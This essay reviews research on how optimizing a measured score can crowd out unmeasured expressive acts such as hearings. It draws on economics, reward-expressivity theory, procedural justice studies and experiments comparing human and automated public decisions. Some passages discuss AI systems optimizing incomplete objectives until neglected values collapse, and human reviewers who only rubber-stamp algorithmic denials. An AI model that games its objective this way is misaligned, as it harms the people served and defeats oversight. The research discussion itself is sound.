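Holmström and Milgrom argue that when two tasks compete for a worker's effort, a bonus for one draws effort away from the other. When setting a bonus for measured work, the employer should therefore start from the value of an extra unit of that work and subtract the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the two are equal, the best bonus is zero. Their best-known example is teachers' pay. A bonus for test scores can reduce the time teachers spend on curiosity and creative thinking, so a flat salary may be better.

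A flat salary works only if the employees would do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. Many officials would, because they have habits, consciences and colleagues. A program that chooses whatever scores highest has nothing comparable to make it do a task that doesn't raise its score.

### A hundred hours

Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week. It spends *a* hours assessing claims and *m* hours meeting claimants, and the true value of the week's work is 10√*a* + 6√*m*. The square roots mean that each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. Suppose also that meetings never change a decision, so the second term is purely expressive.

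At the best split, one more hour would add the same value whether it went to assessment or meetings, so 5/√a = 3/√m. This gives about 73.5 hours of assessment and 26.5 hours of meetings, and the week is then worth 116.6.

Now suppose the managers score only the assessment, 10√a. The office moves all its hours to assessment. Its score rises by 17 per cent, but the true value of its work falls by 14 per cent, even though nobody in the office opposes meetings.

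| How the office splits its time | Assessment hours | Meeting hours | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 73.5 | 26.5 | 85.7 | 116.6 |
| Highest score | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Highest score with at least 10 meeting hours | 90 | 10 | 94.9 | 113.8 |
| Stopping short of the highest score | 95 | 5 | 97.5 | 110.9 |

A floor of ten meeting hours recovers about five sixths of the lost value, even though ten hours is well below the ideal. The first hour of meetings adds 6 and takes only about 0.5 away from assessment. To set a useful floor, the managers have to know that meetings matter, but not exactly how much.

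The final row shows an office that stops at 95 hours of assessment. It gets about 82 per cent of the possible gain in score and suffers only about a third of the loss, because the last few meeting hours are the most valuable. This is the argument for limiting how hard a system optimizes when its objective may be wrong. Several computer scientists have proposed such limits, according to the survey of earlier work in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

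In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the general problem of an incomplete objective. In their model, a person gets utility from many attributes of the world, but resources are limited and the objective of the system working for that person refers to only some of the attributes. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

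That is much worse than the office's loss of 14 per cent, which is limited because meeting hours can't go below zero, and at zero they simply add nothing to the week's value. We can remove the limit by changing the second term to 6 ln m, which falls without end as m approaches zero. The week is then worth about 72 when meetings take a hundredth of an hour and about 45 when they take a ten-thousandth, while the score hardly changes. So the result depends on how bad it is to lose the neglected thing entirely. The square root is probably more realistic for a benefits office, but something closer to the logarithm might fit a nursing home where nobody ever spoke to the residents.

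Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can help to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, or to let the person update the objective over time. The office could make such updates by reviewing its score each year, provided someone noticed that the meetings were gone.

These models are not specific to expressive value. The m hours could equally be spent on fire drills, which also take time and seldom appear in the figures.

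### When the neglected act survives

The prediction fails if meetings help with what the managers measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual economic definitions. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. An official who has met a claimant may need less time to understand the file, in which case a bonus for assessment also encourages meetings.

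Meetings can also raise the score directly, by improving decisions. Suppose a third of their value comes from better decisions. The score becomes 10√a + 2√m, and the office now holds nearly four hours of meetings without anyone telling it to. The true value is 109.8, well above the 100 it reaches when meetings add nothing to the score. If all the meetings' value came from better decisions, they would have no expressive value to lose, and the office would choose the best split by pursuing its score.

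If the office had assessed every claim after 70 hours, it could hold meetings in the time left without lowering its score. The meetings would not raise the score either, so whether they took place would depend on the officials.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

So far the remedy has been to add what is missing to the objective. For some goals this is impossible if the objective is a Markov reward, the most common form in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding what they do. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events can affect it only if the state records them.

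In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a Markov reward can capture. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. One way to specify a task is to list the acceptable policies, and a reward expresses that task if all of them earn the same total and every other policy earns less. They proved that for some environments and some lists, no Markov reward can express the task.

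One of their counterexamples has the structure of a ceremony whose two halves must match. Suppose a registrar can open and close a citizenship ceremony in either Welsh or English. Either language is fine, but the ceremony must close in the language in which it opened. The reward gives one number for each language in the opening and one for each language in the closing. Adding the rewards for the two matching ceremonies counts each of these four numbers once, and so does adding the rewards for the two mismatched ones. The sums are equal, so the matching ceremonies cannot both earn more than both mismatched ones.

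Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state at the closing also records the language of the opening, the reward can give a point for closing in the same language, and the matching ceremonies score highest. Here the program has to store only one extra fact. But if the reward had to depend on the full history, a ceremony with twenty such choices would have more than a million histories to distinguish. That growth is one reason Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside.

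Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists could not be expressed as a reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies on a list became less alike. Their paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

Another of their counterexamples seems trivial but is more troubling for expressive value. Two policies that differ only in a state that never occurs always earn the same total reward. Suppose two officials each politely refuse a claimant, who says nothing. Had he begun to explain himself, one official would have listened and the other would have cut him off. If respect depends partly on what someone would have done, a reward for what actually happened misses this difference. Memory doesn't help, because the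 difference never appears in what happened. The office could use trained actors to test its officials, but it would learn how they react only in the situations it thought to stage.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, September 2026) puts these results in a wider framework. It compares a reward to the form of a sentence and a preference among policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. We can then ask which meanings a given language for goals can express. The 2021 theorem shows only that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate it as if it held in every finite environment, which is too strong. If the registrar had a single choice between Welsh and English, a reward could favour either language or treat them equally.

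Their list of alternatives includes several languages more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic, which has terms for "always" and "eventually", can directly express the requirement that a ceremony close in the language it opened in. The list also includes constrained objectives, and the floor of ten meeting hours is a simple constraint.

Abel and Ho also describe a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues. A Markov reward can represent a preference among policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how rewards combine over time. Nozick thought that symbolic utility might explain why people sometimes violate the axioms of expected utility, for example by paying extra for certainty. If he was right, no Markov reward can represent those preferences unless the designer redescribes the outcomes and accepts the drawbacks.

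### Acts that lose their worth when done for the score

Even the richest of these languages may fail to capture an act whose value depends on why someone does it. If Scanlon had chosen his wife's anniversary present because an app gave him points for thoughtful presents, she could have had good reason to be disappointed, even if the present was the same.

Nozick noticed that the utility of an outcome can change with the reasons for the action that led to it, so he thought a complete theory would need the utility of an outcome given that someone acted for particular reasons. He also gave an example of a benefit that a person can spoil by aiming at it. Acting generously may help someone keep thinking of himself as generous, but it helps less if he tells himself that this is why he is doing it.

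Giving points only for sincere hearings would not help, since officials would then have a reason to seem sincere.

The more a requirement to hold meetings reduces their value, the fewer hours of them managers should require. In the hundred-hour example, let q be the share of a meeting's value that remains when officials hold it only because they have to. With a floor of ten hours, the week is worth about 94.9 + 19q, which is better than the 100 the office gets without meetings only if q is more than about 0.27. If the managers required the full 26.5 hours, q would have to be more than about 0.46. When q is 0.2, requiring ten hours is worse than requiring none, although requiring about an hour and a half would still be slightly better than none.

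Acts with a fixed public form probably keep a large share of their expressive value when people perform them because they are required. A witness who takes an oath only because the court demands it has still taken the oath. Courts hold hearings because the law requires them, and few people think this makes the hearings worthless. Condolences, thanks and most apologies keep a much smaller share.

One way to protect expressive value is to reserve time for meetings without scoring what happens in them. Like Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary, this doesn't ensure that people use the time well, and some officials will catch up on email instead of listening.

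Another is to use the score for choosing people without making it their reason for acting. Nozick remarks that evolution gave us desires that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but that men are not eager to become sperm donors. A process can select for something without producing a desire for it. Similarly, an office could promote officials whose claimants tend to feel heard, and some of those officials might simply care what claimants say. Training a program toward a score also doesn't determine whether the program acts for the sake of the score. But if officials who only imitate listening make claimants feel just as heard, the office will promote them too.

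## Public administration research on ceremony, contact and burden

The hundred-hour office dropped its meetings because they added nothing to its score. Many real organisations do nearly the opposite, commissioning reports that nobody reads and consulting the public after making up their minds. Since the 1960s, political scientists and sociologists have tried to explain such acts, mostly by asking what they do for the organisation. Other researchers have studied what happens to members of the public who deal with an office, who may leave feeling respected or humiliated.

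### Why organisations keep acts that seem to do no work

Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, asked why the public often stops pressing for the regulation of business once a law has passed, even if the law delivers little of what it promised. He drew on psychology and earlier studies of American regulation, not on new fieldwork. He distinguished an interest in resources from an interest in symbols, which suggest that a threat has been dealt with. He argued that regulated firms tend to get resources because they are few and well organised, while the wider public stops pressing once it has a statute and an agency with a reassuring name.

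People may also go quiet because they don't care or have given up, as Edelman recognised, and a study of what a law achieved can't show why they did. But if he is right, a symbolic act can be a cheap substitute for help. An office could introduce hearings like Owen's so that fewer claimants ask why the savings limit is so low.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that the ordinary structure of organisations is partly ceremonial. In their account, organisations adopt certain departments, experts and procedures because society regards them as proper. This makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings in money and helps it survive, whether or not the procedures work. For example, a firm's econometric analyses can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses to show that they were prudent.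 The paper offers six propositions and many examples but no new data.

Such ceremonies often get in the way of the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations leave professionals alone, keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", Meyer and Rowan write. Even inspections become ceremonies. Meyer and Rowan don't regard decoupling as fraud, because employees who are publicly committed to the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

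This complicates the prediction that optimizing offices will stop holding hearings. An office that optimizes for its own survival will keep any ceremony its funders expect. But Meyer and Rowan argue that ceremonies last partly because nobody compares them with results, and they warn that matching structure closely to activity "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". A case-management program that logs the length and outcome of every hearing would produce that record, and a manager could use it to argue for closing the counter.

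Automation can also be a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan observe that using an accepted technology makes an organisation look rational and modern, whether or not the technology is efficient. So Marta's office may have bought its program partly to impress the ministry. If so, the office replaced one symbolic act with another meant for a different audience.

In 1981 the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March described a similar habit in decision-making. Drawing mainly on earlier research, they argued that organisations gather far more information than they use. People "ask for reports and do not read them", in a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog post about their paper. Their best-known explanation is that gathering information signals competence. Where people admire rational choice, a thick file makes a decision look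 sound even if the file didn't influence it.

They also offered explanations that don't involve symbolism. Managers may have more information than they can absorb, and the staff who collect it may not be the ones who need it. People may also collect too much because they expect to be blamed for a bad decision, or ignore reports because they suspect colleagues of slanting them. An unread report on its own is therefore weak evidence of symbolism.

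None of these theories requires expressive value in the philosophers' sense. Quiet voters, confident investors and a reputation for competence are all results, so an objective that measured them could preserve the ceremonies. The audience for a ceremony is also rarely the person whose case is being decided. For example, a transcript of Owen's hearing might impress an auditor even if it did nothing for Owen.

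### Being heard when the decision cannot change

Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how authorities reach decisions, applies more directly to Owen. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker found that people thought a trial fairer if they controlled the presentation of their own case. They thought this was because people who control the evidence expect a better result. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later suggested another reason, which is that being heard shows people that the group whose authority is judging them sees them as full members. If so, people should value a hearing even when it can't affect the result.

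Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates, who worked toward a goal that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before he set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

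The students who spoke too late resemble Owen, and those who never spoke resemble Marta. The difference between the two groups is some of the best evidence that people care about being heard for more than practical reasons. The extra benefit of speaking beforehand shows that they also care about influence. But a few students may have hoped that the experimenter would relent, and a work goal in a laboratory matters much less than a housing benefit. Adler could also count the feeling of fair treatment as one more good consequence.

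In a 1987 study of people who had dealt with the police or the courts, Tyler found that having a chance to speak made the procedure seem fairer only if they believed the authority had considered what they said. An official who types while someone is talking would probably lose this benefit, although one who convincingly pretended to listen might keep it.

Having the chance to speak may matter more than using it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the procedure seemed, but speaking did not. This could greatly reduce the time spent on hearings. If an office offered everyone twenty minutes and one claimant in five accepted, hearings would take an average of four minutes per claimant. The offer would have to be real, and claimants who are afraid of officials might be the least likely to accept it.

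A good procedure doesn't make up for a bad result. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed research that found satisfaction with a result depends more on whether it seems fair, while opinions of the institution depend more on the procedure. Owen could be just as unhappy about the refusal as Marta and still think better of the office. Most studies of voice come from Western countries, usually the United States, so the effect could be weaker where people don't expect officials to ask their opinion.

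### From caseworkers to screens to systems

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Lipsky studied street-level bureaucrats, his term for the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have wide discretion over benefits and penalties, and he argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become government policy. They are supposed to respond to each person as an individual but have too many people to deal with, and many cope by processing clients in bulk.

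So dealing with a human official instead of receiving a letter would not guarantee Marta a real hearing. In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka drew on eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. He found that the pressure of the job pushes many officials toward a narrower idea of their role, such as enforcing rules, caring for a few clients or processing everyone with indifference. In a later account of the book, Zacka (2018) explains that officials often do not notice this change.

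*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers replaced street-level officials in two Dutch cases, student grants and traffic enforcement. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were, or called a dean to hear about their progress. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided anybody who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

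In the mid-1960s computers began to store the files and print the decisions. As the computers took on more of the work, the agency had to standardize each step. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still handle cases but enter the facts into fixed forms, and decision trees leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes the decision from data. Its designers matter most, and the remaining contact with the public is mainly through helpdesks and objections.

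Bovens and Zouridis were interested in discretion and the rule of law, so they did not list the expressive acts that are lost. But their account suggests which ones tend to disappear at each step, for better and worse.

| Change | Respectful acts that tend to disappear | Demeaning acts that tend to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| From street to screen | Unprompted calls; interest in details that have no field on the form | Awards based on an official's view of how a girl or a car owner should live |
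| From screen to system | Listening before the decision; refusing someone in person; visible mercy | Displays of suspicion or contempt at the counter |

Traffic enforcement is an example of the second step. If a speeding driver explains that his wife is in labour, the officer who stopped him can let him off with a warning. A camera sends the same fine to everyone, so he would have to appeal to get any leniency. But a camera also can't single out a driver because he is black, which an officer can do.

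Computers were one cause of these changes, and the growth of the Dutch grant scheme was another, because officials could not have phoned every student once there were many more of them. The meaning of the grant may also have changed. The ministry had treated it more as a favour than a right, but a student who is entitled to money doesn't need an official to take an interest in him. By that reasoning, an automatic payment could express more respect than a friendly phone call.

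More recent research from Denmark suggests that contact with officials survives where decisions require their judgement. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four policy areas. In illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, software made 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions without any official. In the fourth area, help for people returning to work after a long illness, officials handled every case and spoke with people relatively often, because they had to judge whether someone was able to work.

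This fits the earlier model, in which managers keep meetings if the meetings improve what they measure. It also fits a less comforting reading, that the Danish agencies kept conversation only where they needed it for information. Roehl and Crompvoets chose the areas for their differences in professional and political complexity, so the study can't show that the agencies kept contact because they needed information.

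Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, interviewed 43 insiders across Danish government. They thought automation could support good administration, for example through equal treatment, but could also undermine it. Roehl identified six values at stake, including carefulness, responsiveness and respect for individual rights. He concluded that agencies could expect the risks once they automated decisions, but that managers had to work actively for the benefits. These are insiders' perceptions, and claimants may see things differently. Still, his conclusion supports the concern that an office can lose a good practice without anyone deciding to abolish it.

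Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that lost accountability is not inevitable, because it results from how people design the software and the institution around it. They would keep clear lines of human responsibility and ensure that employees can check whether a system is working. They also think AI could make an office more transparent and legitimate. They worry more about losing the variety of moral outlooks that Zacka found among officials doing the same job. A caring official may notice what a strict one misses, and either may question a bad instruction. An office could lose this variety even if it recorded who was responsible in every file.

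### When the official's identity matters

Scholars of representative bureaucracy study whether public employees should resemble the public. Headley, Wright and Meier (2021), in *Bureaucracy, Democracy, and Race*, distinguish three kinds of representation. Passive representation means the workforce resembles the population, for example in race. Active representation means officials promote the interests of the people they resemble. Symbolic representation means the resemblance itself improves how the public sees the agency and makes people more willing to cooperate, even if officials behave no differently.

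The political scientist Frederick Mosher argued in 1968 that a representative workforce has symbolic value because it suggests a service open to people from every background. This is close to what philosophers mean by symbolic value. Most later research has instead studied outcomes such as trust and cooperation. If Owen trusted the office more because the official came from his neighbourhood, a manager could measure that increase in trust.

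Headley and colleagues interviewed people in two cities where many residents and police officers are people of colour. The residents wanted a more diverse force, but cared more about how officers treated people. The researchers conclude that representation helps only if officers treat people at least decently, and that it may otherwise do harm. The interviews illustrate a theory but don't isolate the effect of identity, because officers of different races may also have behaved differently. Survey experiments can vary identity alone.

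The limit matters for the debate about human contact, because an official who shares a client's background can't make up for a contemptuous interview. But a computer program has no race or home town that could show people like Owen that the service is open to them. An office that automates its decisions may therefore lose this symbol even if every decision stays the same.

### When contact degrades people

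The strongest case for automation comes from people for whom in-person service was a burden. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), describe three costs of dealing with the state. Learning costs are the effort of finding out about a programme and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and journeys. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of autonomy from having to satisfy an official.

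Herd and Moynihan argue that governments choose these burdens, sometimes deliberately, to restrict a policy without openly changing it. People who are poor, less educated or in bad health often find the burdens hardest to bear. The state can also take on the work itself. American Social Security tracks workers' earnings for decades, so retired people don't have to prove what they earned, and few would say the government disrespects them by not asking.

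Joe Soss found evidence of humiliation when he interviewed recipients of two American programmes for *Lessons of Welfare* (1999). One programme, means-tested cash aid for poor families, required regular reviews. Many of its recipients described demeaning encounters and had learned that speaking up was pointless or risky. The other was disability insurance for people who had worked. Its agency mostly left recipients alone and responded when they called, and these recipients were more likely to think that government listened to people like them.

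Here the people with less compulsory contact felt more respected, though contact may not fully explain the difference, because American society also looks down on cash welfare more than on disability insurance. But Soss found that mothers on welfare were more hopeful about taking part if their children attended Head Start, a preschool programme that involves parents in decisions. Contact with officials could therefore teach people either that they mattered or that they didn't.

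Automation can remove some of the burden. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it spares people visits to offices and time in queues. Automation can also spare them from describing a failed marriage in person to an unsympathetic official.

But removing the official doesn't always remove the burden. An online form can include the same intrusive questions, and claimants who use self-service do work that a clerk once did. Parviainen and colleagues suggest that suspicion of fraud could be one motive for automated systems that monitor people on benefits, so claimants who no longer face a suspicious official may still be under constant suspicion from the state.

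Agencies can sometimes reduce the burden and keep the interview. Eric Giannella, Tatiana Homonoff and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with about 65,000 people applying for food assistance in Los Angeles. Some applicants could phone for the required interview when it suited them instead of waiting for a call at an assigned time. This raised approvals, so the assigned call times were evidently part of the obstacle.

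The evidence on burden counts heavily against the idea that offices should preserve human contact in general, but it doesn't show that procedures are meaningless. If one interview can convey to a claimant that the state despises her, another could presumably convey that it respects her. Replacing both with a letter prevents the insult but also removes the chance to show respect. A claimant who has met only contemptuous officials is still better off with the letter.

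### Reviewers who only approve

Offices that automate often keep a person in the process to reassure the public or satisfy the law. A human "in the loop" has to act before a decision takes effect, while one "on the loop" supervises and can override it. Parviainen and colleagues point out that the system can limit the person's control in either position by shaping what they see and do. If a screen shows a recommendation, a risk score and a button marked "approve", disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

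In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on such oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer. The reviewer's sign-off is the kind of ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described.

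In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a private American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process helped to pay doctors faster for routine claims. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's approval of a denial did not show that the doctor had considered the case.

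If the system makes mistakes, a reviewer who doesn't read will miss them and patients will lose money, but that harm has nothing to do with expression. To isolate the expressive loss, suppose every denial was correct. A patient who learned about the 1.2 seconds could still complain that the company had told her a doctor was responsible for a judgment that no doctor had made. An openly automatic denial would not have misled her, so a nominal review can be worse than none, even though it appears to keep more of the human procedure.

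European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation can't avoid the rule against solely automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. Token review doesn't count, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

Such a standard is hard to enforce from the records. Suppose reviewers overturn only one recommendation in two hundred. They might be approving recommendations without reading them, or the system might be right 99.5 per cent of the time. An auditor could learn more by slipping files with obvious errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would show whether they were reading for mistakes, but not whether they would also read Owen's explanation about his mother, which could not change the answer.

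## Survey experiments on human and automated decisions

When an office replaces its officials with a program, the speed, the error rate and the forms usually change too. If claimants complain, it is hard to tell whether they miss the officials or dislike the new forms. Researchers can avoid this problem with a survey experiment. They write a short description of an invented case, called a vignette, in several versions that differ in who or what decides. They randomly assign each person one version to read, so a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the difference between the versions.

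Some of these experiments test whether people prefer a human when the result is the same. Others measure how much accuracy, time or money people would give up for a human or for some other safeguard.

### The same notice with and without a signature

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, came close to comparing Marta's letter with one from an official. They showed official notices to 4,250 people whose ages, genders and education matched those of the German population. The notices concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place and a graduate applying for a master's course. Half the participants saw notices signed by an official. The rest saw the same notices unsigned, with an opening sentence stating that the decision was entirely automated. Everyone rated the fairness of the decision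 and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The signed notices scored 0.42 points higher, but the gap depended on the reasons in the notice. It was about half a point or more if the notice gave no reasons, cited only "applicable regulations" or listed general criteria. It fell to about 0.2 if the notice also explained the individual case, for example by telling the mother that her chosen daycare centres were full. For the master's course, it almost disappeared.

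Marta's letter stated the rule and her figure, so it resembles the notices that explained the case. If the German results apply to her, a signature would have added little. An explanation can show that the decision took account of her circumstances, which is part of what respect requires. It can also reassure her that the decision was correct, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

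In the university case, readers found signed notices equally fair whether the notices explained the decision or only cited the regulations. Readers may have assumed that an official who signs a letter has thought about the decision.

A signature is also a very small amount of human contact, so 0.42 points is not an estimate of what Owen's interview was worth.

An earlier American experiment compared different degrees of human involvement. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people to rate procedures for ordering police searches, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where refugees should live. Each participant read about only one procedure, applied to all three cases. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

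| Who decides | Fairness, all cases | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| A human who always does their own analysis as well as using an algorithm | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

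People rated the human a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm overall, but no fairer for police searches. They also saw little difference between a human who did all the work and one who usually relied on the algorithm. If they mainly valued a person's attention to each case, they should have objected more to the human who relied on the algorithm. They did in school admissions, where the human decision-maker was a board instead of a single official.

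One explanation for the quarter-point gap is that people want an official to be able to override the algorithm, which was impossible only in the fully automated version. The gap therefore partly reflects the loss of a safeguard. The result also suggests that many people would tolerate an official who rarely reviews cases, at least when the case is not their own.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested how a hearing affects the perceived fairness of human and artificial judges. Participants read vignettes about a consumer refund, a bail decision and a criminal sentence. They thought a human judge was fairer than an artificial one. But the artificial judge seemed fairer when it gave the parties a hearing, and when it gave a decision people could understand. An artificial judge that did both could seem about as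 fair as a human judge who did neither.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hearings matter because a person listens. Participants may have thought that a program would make a better decision if both sides had spoken. Or they may have thought that a court shows respect by letting people speak, whether a person or a program processes their words. The second explanation would fit the view that institutions express attitudes through the procedures they choose.

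### What people find impersonal

Fairness ratings don't show what people object to. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in Britain to think aloud about cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion. One of the main themes was the lack of a human touch. One participant said sarcastically that an automatic refusal of promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Another said there was "no sense of negotiation", and a third called the computer "rude".

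Only some of these complaints concern expression. A person could want to negotiate for practical reasons, since negotiation might have changed the result. Calling a computer rude is a complaint about its attitude, though it presumably had none. The remark in the title was an objection to judging people by statistics about others. The same objection would apply to a human clerk who used those statistics.

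Binns and colleagues also ran two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people, that compared ways of explaining a computer's decision. Neither included a human decision-maker. When each person saw only one kind of explanation, the kind generally made little difference to how just the decision seemed. It mattered more when people could compare several explanations of similar refusals, and they were particularly critical of explanations that pointed to a similar past customer.

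The researchers considered asking about respectful treatment with questions from earlier research, such as whether people had been able to express their views. They dropped these questions because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer in an imaginary case. This difficulty is a problem for the whole field, because such questions come closer to measuring expressive value than a general question about fairness does.

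### When people choose the machine

Preferences for human decision-makers are far from universal. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer admissions decisions than a university committee. In another, public employees thought humans were fairer for complex tasks but algorithms were fairer for simple ones. Comparing Marta's savings with a limit is one of the simplest decisions an official can make.

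In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) gave 212 participants, nearly all students, a real choice with money at stake. Most participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle, and the researchers then put them in pairs. A decision-maker could redistribute the tokens within each pair. Participants could ask for the decision-maker to be an uninvolved person, whom the researchers had told to be fair, or an algorithm based on about 500 people's answers to an earlier survey.

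Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. In one version of the experiment, everyone in the group knew which of two paintings the others preferred, which can be enough to make people favour those who share their taste. Participants chose the algorithm just as often without this information, so fear of bias doesn't seem to explain their choice.

But when they saw the results, they rated decisions by a human about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. This estimate controls for the tokens each person gained or lost and for whether the decision followed a consistent principle. The advantage is fragile, since it was half as large and no longer statistically significant in a different analysis that included people who had no choice of decision-maker.

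The choices and the ratings don't necessarily contradict each other. Before the decision, an algorithm based on hundreds of opinions may seem safer than one stranger. Afterwards, people may like the thought that someone considered their case. But the stranger saw only the tokens and never spoke to the participants, so those who chose the algorithm gave up little attention.

Preferences also depend on who the human decision-maker is. In a 2021 experiment by the political scientists Miller and Keiser, summarised in Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, 394 Americans read that a town was considering either a police officer or a red-light camera for a dangerous junction. Some saw a photograph of two black officers and others a photograph of two white officers. Among black respondents, 43 per cent preferred the camera after seeing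 the black officers and 59 per cent after seeing the white officers. The photographs made no significant difference to white respondents' preferences.

This looks like an effect of symbolic representation, but fear of being searched is another possible reason. According to Université Laval, 36 per cent of the black respondents who saw white officers ranked the likelihood of a search among their two most important considerations, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw black officers. A camera can't search anyone, so preferring it may simply be a way to avoid a search. The sample is also small, with only 116 black respondents, so the 16-point difference in preference amounts to about nine people.

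In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022) asked Americans to choose between human and AI reviewers to check whether welfare applications were complete and applicants were eligible. The reviewers varied in training, and the human reviewers also varied in race and gender. Respondents of all races tended to prefer a black woman with five or six years of training. Black respondents had no clear preference between AI and officials of other races. Overall, respondents expected AI to be more efficient but worse at treating applicants equitably.

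How much these respondents valued a human decision-maker therefore depended on who that person was. Claimants might lose something they cared about if an office closed a counter staffed by people from their neighbourhood, but they might not mind if the staff were strangers.

### Whether people simply expect humans to be more accurate

The main alternative to an expressive explanation is that people prefer human decisions because they expect humans to make fewer mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that occurs through another factor and the part that does not. Here that factor was how accurate people thought the procedure was.

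Each extra point of perceived accuracy was associated with about 0.6 extra points of fairness. People rated the human 0.07 points more accurate than the algorithm, so accuracy can account for about 0.04 points of the 0.25-point fairness gap. About 0.21 points remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. By contrast, perceived accuracy explained more than half of the advantage that the careful combination of human and algorithm had over the human alone.

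So people in this experiment disliked fully automated decisions for some reason other than expecting errors. They may have felt that such decisions fail to show respect. They may also have worried that the algorithm would treat minorities unfairly, or that nobody could overrule it in an unusual case. The accuracy question didn't cover these worries, because it was only about the estimate behind the decision, such as the risk of an assault. The remaining 0.21 points could include all of these concerns.

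Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia reached nearly the opposite conclusion about judges. In their experiments, the advantage of human judges came more from beliefs about accuracy and thorough consideration than from doubts about whether the parties had a chance to speak or the judge understood them. But thoroughness is ambiguous, because a judge who reads the whole file is less likely to make a mistake and also treats the parties as people whose case is worth reading.

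*Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, by Bansak and Paulson, reports an experiment in which about 9,000 Americans were told how decision-makers performed and chose between them for bank loans and pretrial release. Bansak and Paulson varied whether each decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, how many borrowers defaulted or defendants committed crimes, and how often it wrongly turned down white and minority applicants or defendants.

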